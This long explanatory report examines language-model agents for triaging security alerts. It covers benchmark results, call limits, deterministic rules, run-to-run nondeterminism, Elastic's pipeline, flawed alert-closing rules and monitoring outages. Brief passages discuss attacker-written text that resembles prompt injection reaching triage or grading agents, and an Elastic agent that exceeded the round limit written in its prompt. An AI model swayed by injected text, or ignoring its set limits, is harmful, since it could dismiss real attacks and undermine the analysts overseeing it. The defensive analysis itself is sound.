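| Agents | Missed attack alerts (of 54) | Escalated benign alerts (of 246) | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
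| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The full system's advantage was statistically clear only over the version without a Judge. The other differences are too small to show which version is better. A SOC that cares most about missed attacks might reasonably try the Strategist and Judge without the Adversary, a version that used less than half as many tokens as the full system.

The Strategist did well on its own while using only about a third more tokens than Direct-Prompt. Its instructions may explain much of this. They describe dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and tell the agent to try other search terms and time windows when a search finds little. If the alert itself contains signs of an attack, such as the name of an attacker's tool, the agent should generally escalate even when its searches find nothing else. The experiments do not isolate the effect of these instructions. Giving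 ReAct the same ones would be an easy way to test it.

### How far the results carry

The instructions suited this test particularly well. They include a note that for scanning, the alert text may be the only sign of an attack, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of a web server. The researchers adjusted the prompts on 170 alerts kept out of the evaluation, but those alerts came from the same four days and the same attack. AIDA caught only one of the five attack alerts that did not come from web scanning.

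The benchmark's rule counts show that its main sample is narrow. Two rules for web server errors raised 220 of the attack alerts and no benign ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed everything else would have missed five attack alerts, caused no false alarms and run no searches. Its F1 score would be 0.989, higher than AIDA's 0.958. Nobody could have chosen those two rules without first seeing the labels, and on another network a broken link could trigger them. But the sample can't measure how well an agent finds attacks that look like ordinary work.

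Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA, with the same prompts, on a second scenario from the same dataset, in which the attack included scanning, password cracking, remote commands and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated 2 of 317 benign ones. The paper does not break down the 20 alerts by type of attack. The alert AIDA missed was part of a scan. The Strategist searched for a web path that appeared only once in the scan and found only the original alert, and the other two agents accepted the result. A search for the attacker's address might have revealed the scan, but more searches of the same kind would only have used up calls.

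The results also depend on the model. On the 300-alert sample, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's F1 score of 0.952, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.098. Extra rounds helped GPT-OSS 120B, which corrected seven wrong proposals without spoiling any correct ones, but they hurt Llama 3.1 8B, which corrected 18 and made 33 correct ones wrong. Neither scenario came from a working SOC, and Tsegai and colleagues suggest testing AIDA on independently collected SOC telemetry.

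### What the difference would mean for 10,000 alerts

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, and attacks caused 100 of them. This example assumes that Direct-Prompt and AIDA would each miss the same share of attack alerts and escalate the same share of benign alerts as it did in the main sample, where attacks caused 18% of alerts.

| | Direct-Prompt (3 calls) | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attack alerts | 40 | 3 |
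| Escalated attack alerts | 60 | 97 |
| Escalated benign alerts | 10 | 116 |
| All alerts sent to analysts | 70 | 213 |
| Model cost | 160 dollars | 1,090 dollars |

The number of benign alerts in AIDA's column is 12/1,022 × 9,900, or about 116. The same calculation for Direct-Prompt, with one false alarm, gives about 10. Direct-Prompt's cost is based on $0.016 per alert, the lowest figure reported for the five designs, which should be Direct-Prompt's because it used the fewest tokens.

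AIDA would send analysts 37 more attack alerts and 106 more false alarms, and would cost 930 dollars more. That is about three false alarms and 25 dollars for each additional attack alert. If an analyst needs ten minutes to clear a false alarm (an invented figure), the extra ones would take almost 18 hours. Most SOCs would probably accept that for 37 more attack alerts, although several of those alerts might belong to one intrusion that analysts already knew about.

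The share of alerts that AIDA escalates would fall from 18.4% to 2.1%, because 95% of the alerts it escalated in the benchmark were attacks. A planner who applied the 18.4% directly would expect 1,840 escalations and might reject the system needlessly. However, fewer than half of the escalated alerts would be attacks.

The false alarm figures are rough. Direct-Prompt's estimate is based on a single benign alert, and a 95% confidence interval for its error rate gives a range of about 2 to 55 false alarms. For AIDA, the range is about 67 to 202. AIDA escalated 1.2% of benign alerts in the first scenario and 0.6% in the second, where attacks caused 6% of alerts, so a lower share of attacks did not clearly lead to more false alarms. The missed-attack figures are less reliable, because they assume that nearly all of the 100 attack alerts come from web scanning.

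### Experiments that changed only the limit

In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026) ran a controlled experiment on the same agent with limits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 calls. The agent, running on DeepSeek V4-Flash, searched a network of linked concepts and data tables to answer questions about a fictional bicycle factory, not about security. The program gave the agent its call budget at the start and a warning when about 80% was gone.

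On the larger set of 258 questions, the agent answered 63.6% correctly with a limit of 10 calls. Accuracy rose steeply as the limit increased to 30, then levelled off. Over the same range, the number of questions on which the agent ran out of calls fell from 118 to 11. Once it rarely ran out, the average investigation settled at about 13 turns. A limit near that average would therefore cut off many of the longer investigations, which may well be the difficult ones.

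Wu and colleagues found a similar curve on ExCyTIn-Bench. Its 589 test questions concern eight attacks on a fictional company, and the agent answers them by searching up to 57 tables of logs. A correct answer earns 1 point, and an incomplete one can earn part of a point for intermediate findings. Scores rose sharply between 5 and 15 turns and levelled off between 15 and 25. The model o4-mini scored about 0.07 with 5 turns and 0.37 with 25, while smaller models such as GPT-4.1 nano gained less.

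Some of that rise comes from the scoring. An agent that gives no answer before the limit scores zero, so a low limit lowers the score even if the agent was making progress. In a triage program that escalates unfinished investigations to analysts, a low limit would give the analysts more work rather than cause more missed attacks.

The agents in ExCyTIn-Bench also had to work out how the logs were organised. In the example where GPT-4o found the sign-in, it ran 15 searches before answering. Five looked up table names or columns, and two more failed with errors. ALERT-BENCH's prepared search tools make most of this work unnecessary, which may be one reason its agents could work with so few calls. A team that gives its agent a raw query language should probably allow more calls than one that provides four well-designed search tools.

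More attempts can also raise scores. With one style of prompt, GPT-4o's average score on ExCyTIn-Bench rose from 0.354 to 0.563 when it could try each question up to three times, using about 21 turns instead of 11. But this method kept the highest-scoring attempt, which a SOC can't do because it doesn't know the correct verdict. Self-Consistency, which uses a majority vote instead, missed more than half of the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH.

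These two tests differ from triage in a more basic way, because every question had an answer somewhere in the data. Dragic and colleagues wrote each question from a database query that they knew returned a result, and Wu and colleagues built theirs from alerts about real attack methods. With a benign alert, there may be nothing to find, however long the agent searches. The two curves show how many calls an agent needs to find evidence that exists, but not how many unsuccessful searches justify dismissing an alert.

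*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on SIABench, a benchmark that pairs each alert with a recording of the relevant network traffic. GPT-5 missed 3 of the 55 attack alerts and escalated none of the 80 false ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed 1 and escalated 7, and GPT-4o mini missed 8 and escalated 34. These miss rates are far below the 40% or more in ALERT-BENCH, perhaps because agents there often failed to find the right records. But the alerts and models also differed, so the comparison can't show how much supplying the evidence helped.

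SIABench did not vary the limit either, but its longer investigations show how often agents ran out of turns. GPT-5 ran out on about 4% of questions and gave a wrong answer on 15%. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 5% and 11%. A higher limit could therefore have helped with only a minority of these two models' failures. Llama 3.1 8B ran out on 63% of questions, but it tended to repeat the same commands, so more turns would mostly have led to more repetition.

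A SOC can look for its own levelling-off point by running its agent on past alerts with known causes. It could start with a generous limit, perhaps 30 calls, and record how many calls each investigation used. It should then repeat the test with lower limits, because an agent told it has ten calls may search differently from one told it has 30. For each limit and kind of alert, the SOC should count missed attacks and unfinished investigations separately. Few SOCs will have enough alerts from real attacks, so most will probably have to stage some attacks of their own.

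## Which alerts should be handled without a language model?

An investigation costs least when it makes no calls to a language model. In deterministic mode, fixed code makes the decision instead. This mode suits alerts whose harmless explanation an engineer can write down in advance. For example, suppose the online shop scans its own website for weaknesses every Monday at 2 a.m., and the scan always raises alerts. A few lines of code can compare each alert's source address and time with the scanner's address and schedule, and dismiss the alerts that match. But if the explanation is too broad, the code will dismiss every attack that fits it.

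### Three ways to divide the work

Two other designs also use fixed code, and vendors sometimes call them deterministic too.

In a fixed-evidence design, code runs the same searches for every alert of a given type, and a model judges the results. Canale's experiment used this design. The program cut each event's payload to 400 characters, and the model could not request more. The design makes the evidence predictable, but an attacker who pads a command with harmless text might push the revealing part past the cut.

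Explain Analyze's *Your Alert Triage Doesn't Need an Autonomous Agent* argues for diagnosing outages with a fixed set of queries for each kind of alert. An engineer who knows the system chooses the queries, a script runs them in parallel, and one call to a model summarises the results. The engineer receives the raw results along with the summary. In the post's example, an agent finds the idle database session that caused a slowdown, but its summary blames a recent software release. More data would not have helped the agent, but an engineer who read the raw results could have caught the mistake. The post reports no measurements. In security triage, raw results would help catch mistakes only in alerts that reach an analyst, because nobody reads the results for dismissed alerts.

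In a checked-verdict design, such as the system Mandal describes, a model interprets the evidence and code decides which answers to accept. If an application has too few days of recorded activity, code in Mandal's system also returns "insufficient evidence" without asking the model to describe the application's normal behaviour.

Letting code make the final decision can reduce accuracy. *MARS* (2026) tested a related design for malware analysis, in which a model makes claims about a file and fixed rules turn the claims into a verdict. On 59 samples, asking the model directly for a verdict was more accurate in all 30 comparisons (three models with ten runs each), by at least 8.5 percentage points. The advantage of fixed rules is that any verdict can be recomputed from the stored claims, using either the original rules or different ones.

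In both these designs, the decision can change when the model's answer changes. The same is true of AIDA, whose search component contains no model but runs searches that a model chose.

### What other programs need from the decision

A program that closes or escalates alerts has to be able to read the decision without interpreting it. The record for one scanner alert might look like this:

```json
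{
  "alert_id": "a-4471",
  "decision": "dismiss",
  "reason": "scheduled_website_scan",
  "rule_version": 14,
  "alert_time": "2026-10-05T02:03:11Z",
  "evidence": ["scan-schedule-88", "web-log-90213"],
  "failed_checks": []
}
```

Every record has the same fields, known as a fixed schema. The triage code also returns an exit status, a number that tells the calling program whether the code finished properly. Zero should mean only that every check ran and the record is complete, not that the alert is harmless. Otherwise, a bug that ended the code early with a zero would dismiss an attack. The calling program should escalate the alert if the status is nonzero or the record is missing.

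Each query needs a time limit, and so does the whole set. Sixteen queries that each take up to 10 seconds could delay an alert by 160 seconds if they run one after another.

The same input should always produce the same output, so that engineers can test a new rule on last year's alerts. The input includes the alert, the rule's version, the company's list of devices and the current time. A query for "the last 24 hours" will find different records tomorrow, so the code should count back from the time of the alert and save the records it finds. An auditor can then replay the decision a year later, even if the SIEM has deleted the original logs.

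Deterministic mode has to work when the model service is down, so its rules can't rely on a model even to extract a user name from the alert.

### Why a model's verdict can change between runs

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt ought to produce the same answer, but often it produces a different one.

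A language model can give different verdicts on the same alert partly because of rounding. Computers store most fractions imprecisely, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, based on work by Thinking Machines Lab, why the order changes between runs. A server processes requests from several customers in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up the sums. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the program picks, and all the text after it may then differ. A triage verdict can therefore depend on how busy the provider's servers are. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because the seed controls only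 the randomness deliberately used to choose tokens.

*The Unseen Variable* reports that in the lab's own demonstration, a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. When the lab made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Differences may be rarer elsewhere. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports only sparse differences, concentrated at a few positions in the text, across thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's service.

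A model can change its verdict between runs, which matters more than a change in wording. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a model at temperature zero to check agent add-ons for security weaknesses. Of 200 labels, 11 (5.5%) changed between runs, and 18 (9%) changed when the prompt was reworded. The variation can be larger when an agent has to find things as well as label them. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran a model-based scanner for software bugs ten times with identical settings. Three runs found, on average, 75.8% of what all ten found together.

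Jajodia and colleagues give some evidence in the other direction. When they repeated security investigations with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, performance varied relatively little on most kinds of task. But an agent can have a stable score and still miss different attacks each time.

A SOC that runs its own model can remove this variation, but the model will run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with its software, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's first version. LLM-42 slows down only the requests that need identical answers, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), so a SOC could use that approach for the call that produces the verdict. Even then, one new log line in the prompt could change the answer, and a wrong verdict would recur each time the same prompt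 was run.

For an audit, saving the model's inputs and outputs is more practical than running the model again. Customers of a commercial service have little choice, because the provider may have replaced the model by then.

### How Elastic combines code and agents

Elastic has published an unusually detailed account of how its own security team triages alerts. Elastic sells the software involved, and all the figures are its own. The pipeline works in this order:

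1. **Closing queries.** Engineers tag each detection rule to choose which checks apply to its alerts. For alerts that involve a network address, the program runs up to 16 queries to find out whether the address belongs to the company. If any query returns a record, the program closes the alert without calling a model.
2. **Enrichment.** More than 20 data sources supply background on each remaining alert. They cover the user's job and devices, logins over the past 7 days, related alerts from the past 72 hours, and the outcomes of similar cases. Later agents read this background instead of repeating the searches.
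3. **A narrow first agent.** It compares the alert and its background with Elastic's published research on attackers. It uses about 50,000 tokens on average, whereas a general agent can use 500,000 or more. If the agent answers "false positive" with high confidence, the program closes the alert.
4. **Specialist agents.** The program opens a case and selects agents by the type of alert, such as one for Windows computers or one for Amazon's cloud. They record what happened, but their prompts forbid them to judge whether it was malicious. This should keep one specialist's opinion from influencing the final verdict.
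5. **A final reviewer.** This agent reads the whole case, compares it with Elastic's published research and gives a verdict, but it can't search the logs for more evidence. If it answers "false positive" with high confidence, the program closes the case and the alert. Otherwise an analyst receives the case with a report.

The order saves money because most of the expensive work happens only when cheaper steps fail to close the alert. But the pipeline can also dismiss an attack at any of three stages. Elastic argues that several stages lower the risk of a wrong closure, which holds for the final reviewer because it sees more evidence than the first agent did. However, an alert closed by a query or by the first agent never reaches the later stages.

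Fixed instructions can also cause an agent to miss evidence. Elastic tells its Mac specialist to trace back at most two steps through the programs that led to an alert, and to stop at programs such as Python and Terminal. These appear constantly in normal work, so the instruction avoids many useless searches. However, attackers also run Python scripts, and the specialist would not find out what started the script. The final reviewer couldn't find out either, because it can look up only the case and Elastic's published research.

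In its description of the pipeline, Elastic reports that investigations that took analysts 30 minutes now take less than 3, and that every automatic closure leaves a record analysts can review. The description doesn't include a missed-attack rate.

### Lower costs, but unknown accuracy

In the second part of Elastic's series, *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*, Jewitt claims a fivefold cost reduction from using the specialist agents instead of one general agent that loads written instructions, called skills, when it needs them. For a Windows alert, the specialists cost $0.69 and the general agent $3.42, a ratio of about 5. (The post's headline figure of 5.7 is the ratio of tokens, not dollars.) For alerts that combine many events, the ratio was only about 2.6.

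These figures are rough. The general agent's figures come from five runs, which used between 218,000 and 786,000 tokens. For the specialists, Jewitt added up the typical usage of each specialist and the final reviewer. The sum appears to leave out the first agent. Including its 50,000 tokens would lower the Windows token ratio from 5.7 to about 4.

Jewitt also gave both designs the same four Mac alerts, once each. The specialist traced the suspicious program's origin all four times, while the general agent did so twice. Jewitt blames the general agent's unpredictable choice of tools, which is plausible, but four runs are too few to show how often it skips this step. The post doesn't compare the accuracy of the verdicts.

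The third part concerns the claim of 60% fewer model calls. Elastic had instructed one of its agents to use no more than 12 rounds, but the agent typically made 14 to 19 model calls. Elastic replaced the limit with a list of three steps and an instruction to give a verdict after the last one, without pursuing any remaining hypotheses. The agent then made 7 to 9 calls. The midpoint of the range fell from 16.5 to 8, a reduction of about 52%, so 60% is a favourable reading.

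This is further evidence that writing a limit in a prompt does not force a model to obey it, although a clear stopping point may help. The instruction to ignore remaining hypotheses could make the agent dismiss an attack it was about to find. Elastic recommends checking that answer quality does not drop, but gives no accuracy figure for this change.

In a later post, Elastic reports that the agents' verdicts matched the analysts' reasons for closing cases 92% of the time, up from 60% before the agents received more context. That context included how analysts had closed earlier cases from the same rule. The 92% figure measures agreement with analysts, who can also be wrong. Analysts also see the agent's verdict first and can accept it with one click, which may itself raise agreement. And if 48 of 50 cases are false positives, as in an example from the post, an agent that always answered "false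 positive" would agree with accurate analysts 96% of the time.

### A rule that closes alerts after a safe login

One of Elastic's queries for closing alerts shows how a simple rule can go wrong. Okta, a service employees use to log in to their company's applications, rates the risk of each login. The query closes an alert if Okta rated even one sign-in check from the alert's source address as low risk in the past 24 hours.

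This reasoning is sensible for some alerts. Suppose an employee at a conference logs in from the hotel with a security key. An hour later, the employee opens the company's cloud account, and a rule raises an alert because the IP address is unfamiliar. The earlier login explains why the address is unfamiliar.

But the published query doesn't check who logged in. It matches only the address, so it can't tell these cases apart:

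| What happened | Does the query close the alert? | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| The travelling employee opens the cloud account from the hotel. | Yes | Dismiss |
| A thief on the same hotel network uses another employee's stolen cloud password. | Yes | Escalate |
| Malware on the employee's laptop copies files from the cloud account. | Yes | Escalate |
| An attacker uses a server from which no employee has logged in. | No | Escalate |

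Many people can share one public address, including everyone in an office or on the same VPN server and many customers of a mobile network. In an office with 500 employees, someone will almost certainly have logged in safely in the past day. The rule would then close nearly every alert it checks from that office, including those caused by a dishonest employee.

A compromised laptop is a harder problem because the employee's login is safe. The malware works from the same address and may use the session that the employee opened. An attacker elsewhere can also route traffic through the infected laptop so that it comes from an address with a recent login.

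The query also has smaller gaps. It doesn't check whether the login succeeded or how the employee logged in, although Elastic's login policies may cover this. It counts back from the time it runs, so it also accepts a login that happened after the suspicious activity.

A stricter rule would require a successful login by the same user, from the same address and device, shortly before the activity. This would keep the rule from dismissing an alert caused by the thief in the hotel, but not one caused by the malware. The rule should therefore close only alerts whose sole cause is an unfamiliar address. If the alert is about copied files or a new administrator account, a safe login doesn't explain it. Tsegai and colleagues instruct their judging model to check whether the specific activity in the alert belongs to an attack, not just whether the machine shows other signs of one. A rule that dismisses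 alerts needs the opposite check, that the evidence explains this activity and doesn't only show that other activity around it was normal.

One advantage of the rule is that it closes an alert only when it finds a record, so if Okta's logs stop arriving, the alert moves on to the next check. A rule that dismissed alerts because it found no failed logins would dismiss more of them when the logs stopped.

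Any one of the 16 queries can close an alert, so their errors add up. If each query wrongly closed 2% of attack alerts, and the errors were independent, the whole set would wrongly close about 28% of them (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The 2% is hypothetical and real errors would overlap, but the example shows why a SOC should measure the error rate of the whole set as well as that of each query.

Reviewing a sample of closed alerts gives only a rough estimate of how many attacks were closed by mistake. If analysts check 300 random closures and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 1% of closures. At 5,000 closures a month, that could still mean up to 50 attack alerts. Staging attacks from a shared network and from a deliberately compromised test laptop would reveal such mistakes faster.

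### Does a model do better than fixed code?

The workflow of Eilertsen and colleagues, covered in the first section, is close to a fixed-evidence design. The model chooses from prepared queries and can also write its own, which fixed code accepts only if they only read data. The code also limits each query to a time window and at most five results. The researchers ran each of four models 100 times on logs from an attack and 100 times on harmless logs. For comparison, they gave the same models only the alert and the log overview, with no further searches.

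The reported accuracy counts "uncertain" as a wrong answer. A SOC would probably send uncertain alerts to an analyst, so the share of runs that ended in a "benign" verdict is more informative.

| Model | Attack dismissed, no searches | Attack dismissed, with searches | Harmless alert dismissed, no searches | Harmless alert dismissed, with searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 0% | 14% | 89% |
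| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 4% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 3% | 63% | 85% |

The searches helped Gemma and Qwen avoid dismissing the attack and helped Haiku recognise harmless activity. The paper states that without searches all the models called the attack benign, but its results show that Haiku and GPT-5 mini almost always answered "uncertain". GPT-5 mini never dismissed anything harmless, with or without searches, so it would not have saved analysts any work.

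Verdicts also varied across repeated runs on the same harmless alert, which Gemma dismissed in 52 runs and called uncertain in the other 48. Because the model chose the searches, the evidence may have differed between runs.

The experiment didn't test using code to decide whether to escalate an alert. In one of the paper's examples, the logs contained 286 failed logins to one account from one address. A fixed rule that counted failed logins might have escalated that attack every time, but the paper doesn't test whether it would also have escalated the harmless logs.

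*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed rules with a small Mistral model in a prototype that triaged six synthetic alerts, including password guessing, a port scan and a known malicious file. Both systems received details about known threats and the importance of the machine. The rules had a recall of 0.75 and the model had a recall of 1.0. Neither escalated a harmless alert.

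With only six alerts, a recall of 0.75 must mean that the rules caught three of four attacks, one fewer than the model. Even if the model's true recall were also 0.75, it would catch all four about 32% of the time. Lazer and colleagues conclude that models can reduce missed detections, which may be true, but this test is far too small to support it. The result also depends on how good the rules were, and an engineer could probably add a rule for the missed attack in a few minutes.

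### Running with the model switched off

Published descriptions of triage agents rarely explain what still works without the model. Explain Analyze gives the clearest account, recommending that engineers get the raw query results immediately and the model's summary when it is ready. If the model service is down, engineers still have all the evidence, but reading it takes longer without the summary.

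A model outage affects triage more, because the model often makes the decision there. If Elastic's pipeline lost its models, the closing queries and the enrichment could still run, and the program could open a case for every remaining alert, but analysts would have no verdicts, specialist reports or recommended actions. In Elastic's example, the first agent closes 5,000 of 10,000 alerts a month. At that rate, a one-day outage would send analysts about 330 alerts instead of at most 170. The program should not loosen the closing queries during an outage, because that would benefit an attacker who can overload the model service.

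Fixed queries also need maintenance. When someone renames a field or moves a service, an old query may return nothing without reporting an error. Explain Analyze recommends giving each set of queries a named owner and regularly reviewing queries whose recent runs have all returned nothing. It also acknowledges that fixed queries can't cover a new kind of incident, so the engineer then receives only the alert.

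### Choosing code, a model or a person

Fixed code should dismiss an alert only if the condition it checks explains the exact activity that triggered the alert and an attacker could not easily meet that condition. The Okta rule fails this test because an attacker on a shared network meets its condition without trying. Code can escalate alerts much more freely because an analyst will see any mistaken escalation.

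| Route | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code escalates | The alert alone is strong evidence of an attack, or a missed attack would be very costly. | Someone uses a decoy password that no employee has. |
| Code dismisses | A tested condition explains this activity and is hard for an attacker to meet. | The shop's scanner sends its scheduled requests. |
| A model investigates | The explanation depends on records that differ from case to case, and the agent can reach those records. | A developer runs an unusual command on a work laptop. |
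| A person decides | Evidence is missing or contradictory, the model is unavailable, or someone has to ask the user. | An administrator creates a new account at night, and no work order mentions it. |

Rules that escalate alerts should run before rules that dismiss them. Otherwise, a rule that trusts the office network could dismiss an alert about a decoy password used from the office.

A model verdict that can close an alert needs the same scrutiny as any other action. For borderline alerts, a SOC could run the model twice and escalate when the verdicts differ. This doubles the cost, and matching verdicts are only weak evidence that the model is right, because it can make the same mistake twice.

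The right way to handle an alert can change. If analysts keep closing one kind of alert for the same reason, an engineer can turn that reason into a rule. Fifty such closures show that the harmless explanation is common, but an attacker might still find it easy to imitate. So the new rule should at first only log the alerts it would have closed, while the SOC tests it with staged attacks. Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* recommends a similar start for the company's commercial triage agent, which doesn't close alerts automatically until a customer turns that feature on. Each rule should also expire on a set date unless an engineer confirms that the explanation still holds.

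## Can monitoring tools hide an incident from the agent that relies on them?

Yes, and the agent's search results may not show that anything is missing. A triage agent sees an attack only through records, and the programs that collect and store those records can break or be switched off by an engineer or an intruder. Security operations centers therefore monitor their monitoring tools. This second layer reveals a gap in the records if it keeps working when the first layer fails and someone acts on its alerts. But it can create a gap of its own if it depends on the same machines as the first layer and people assume that no alerts means no failures, or if it raises so many needless alerts that the team suppresses them.

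The evidence for these claims is uneven. Operators have described outages in which monitoring failed along with the service it covered, but those outages were not attacks and the accounts mention no triage agents. Experiments have measured how often agents dismiss attack alerts after searches that return nothing. Tsegai and colleagues conclude that missed attacks are strongly associated with incomplete retrieval, although they tested poor searches, not broken logging. The arguments against broad exclusions and for most of the remedies below rest on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

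### When the log store fails with the service

In October 2021, the online game platform Roblox was down for 73 hours because Consul, the program its services used to find one another on the network, had become very slow. Roblox (2022) reports that critical monitoring systems also depended on Consul, so engineers lacked data that would have made the fault easier to find. They tried several fixes and found the first of two causes after about 50 hours. The company attributes the delay partly to the missing data and partly to the complexity of the faults. It has since removed the monitoring systems' dependency on Consul.

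AWS (2021) describes a failure on 7 December 2021 in which operators lost their real-time monitoring data. AWS runs its monitoring on an internal network, and a surge of connections overwhelmed the devices that link this network to the main one. The operators worked from logs instead, which showed errors in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. They fixed those errors within two hours, which helped some services, but the network devices took almost five more hours to recover fully. An agent with only those logs might also have found the DNS errors and missed the larger problem with the overloaded devices.

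Security products can fail in this way too. SentinelOne sells software that protects laptops and servers. On 29 May 2025, a flaw in one of its control systems deleted network routes, and customers lost the management console and programmatic access (SentinelOne, 2025). The outage lasted about six and a half hours. The software on customers' machines kept blocking attacks, but security teams could not see what it was blocking (Axios, *SentinelOne says services restored after hours-long outage*, 2025).

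A triage agent would have been safer during those hours than after them, because its searches would have failed and its program could have escalated every alert. Customers regained the console at about 20:11 UTC, but SentinelOne did not finish loading the backlog of data until 10:00 the next morning. During those 14 hours, a search might have run correctly and found nothing because the records were still in a queue.

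An overloaded monitoring service can also return nothing while it still has much of the data. In March 2023, the monitoring company Datadog lost contact with 50–60% of its production Kubernetes machines. Its web pages loaded but displayed no data, according to de Vesine, Thomas and Kowalewski in *Failure is inevitable*. The system waited to show results until it had processed all the relevant data, because an incomplete count can set off a false alarm. Datadog has since changed many products to return partial but accurate results. These help an engineer who knows about the outage, but an agent needs a warning attached to each partial result, or it may treat the result as complete.

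Monitoring bought from a different company can still fail in the same outage as the systems it monitors. When Google Cloud failed in June 2025, some customers lost their monitoring because it also ran there, according to the copy of Google's report that Ventrata posted on its status page. Google also listed errors in Google Security Operations, which includes its SIEM (quoted in Willison, 2025). Grafana Cloud (2025) warned that the same outage might affect all of its products, including alerting, even for customers whose instances ran on AWS or Azure. In October 2025, an AWS outage delayed SentinelOne's threat reports, according to Pingoru's *SentinelOne incident* (2025).

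A failure of this kind may also stop the alerts, leaving the agent nothing to triage. Watching the total number of alerts won't always reveal this. The Illinois SOC's daily total of network alerts varied by more than 100,000, so a source that supplies 3,000 a day could stop without moving the total outside its usual range. The SOC has to watch each source separately.

### When an investigation sets off another alert

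Security tools often do things that security rules are meant to detect. A scanner probes every server, and a triage agent reads the login records of many users. If this activity raises alerts, a team may write an exclusion, which suppresses alerts triggered by a known tool.

Without an exclusion for its own searches, an agent can end up investigating itself. Suppose the online shop has a rule that runs every five minutes and raises an alert for each time a program has read an administrator's login records. An administrator logs in at an odd hour, and the agent reads that person's login records to investigate. The rule's next run raises an alert about the agent's search. The agent investigates by reading the same records again, which sets off another alert.

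One odd login then produces 288 more investigations a day, and forty such logins produce about 11,500. If a second rule also reacts to each investigation, the number of new alerts doubles every five minutes and passes 1,000 after 50 minutes.

A call budget for each alert doesn't stop the loop, because every new alert starts with a fresh budget. The hourly limit for the whole SOC would stop it, but only after the loop had used up calls that real alerts needed. Rejecting duplicate alerts works only if the new alert arrives while the old investigation is still running, and an agent that takes 13 seconds will usually have finished before the rule runs again.

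The easiest fix is to suppress every alert about the agent's account, but this would also suppress alerts about an intruder using the agent's stolen credential. A narrower exclusion would also check the machine, the type of query and the rate. For the shop, it might cover only searches of login records and related alerts, made from the server `triage-01` at up to 60 a minute.

| Activity under the agent's account | Blanket exclusion | Narrow exclusion |
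|---|---|---|
| The agent reads login records from `triage-01`. | No alert | No alert |
| An intruder uses the stolen credential on a laptop. | No alert | Alert, wrong machine |
| An intruder on `triage-01` searches the payment log for card numbers. | No alert | Alert, wrong query type |
| An intruder on `triage-01` runs 400 login searches a minute. | No alert | Alert, rate too high |
| An intruder on `triage-01` runs a few login searches an hour. | No alert | No alert |

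Tighter limits can't close the gap in the last row, because the intruder's searches look exactly like the agent's. The SOC could close it by giving each of the agent's searches a number and suppressing the alert only if a separate record shows that the agent made that search during an open investigation. If `triage-01` writes the record, an intruder who controls that server could forge it, so a gateway on another machine should write it.

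The narrow exclusion needs more upkeep. A new search tool or a move to another server will set off alerts until someone updates the exclusion, and a tired team may widen it instead.

The damage an exclusion does depends on where it is set. An exclusion in an alert rule only stops the alert, so the records stay in the SIEM and a later investigation can find them. An exclusion in the collection software discards the records. An exclusion in a laptop's protective software can stop that software from examining a file at all.

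Datadog reports a related problem with agents that use a language model to grade stored conversations. Text in those conversations can look like prompt injection, which would cause needless alerts. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney explain in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that the company evaluates these agents separately from its chat agents. They acknowledge that the text could still affect a grade, but a grading agent can't call tools or act for a user.

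A triage agent also reads text written by attackers, but exempting it in the same way would be riskier because it calls tools and its verdict can close an alert. A SOC could instead expect suspicious text in the agent's input and raise an alert only when something unusual follows, such as a sudden change in what the agent searches for.

### Logs that stop, arrive late or disappear

Intruders also interfere with monitoring deliberately. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the non-profit MITRE, used to list this under a broad category called Defense Evasion. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the April release split that category into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Defense Impairment covers attempts to break security tools and data pipelines so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening, including disabling logs, clearing old ones and making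 a security tool appear to work normally.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) lists more than 100 hacking groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have interfered with defences. It records that the group Salt Typhoon disabled logging and stopped logs from reaching central storage, and that several malicious programs add their own files to exclusion lists. The catalogue doesn't estimate how often any of this happens, but its examples show that a SOC should not assume an intruder will leave the logs alone.

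If an intruder stops a server's log and then copies its data, the agent will find normal entries and then none. This gap could be evidence, and MITRE ATT&CK advises defenders to look for an unexpected absence of telemetry, including logs that stop suddenly after someone uses a privileged command line. A triage program should therefore escalate an alert if the machine's log stopped around the same time, even if the agent finds nothing else.

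Cost-saving measures can also remove evidence. Some systems keep only a sample of their records. If a system keeps each record with a probability of 10%, an intruder who makes three requests has a 73% chance (0.9³) of leaving no trace in the sample. Sampling works well for measuring how slow a website is, because thousands of similar requests remain, but a security investigation may depend on a single record. Evidence can also be lost when the SIEM deletes records that are older than its retention limit.

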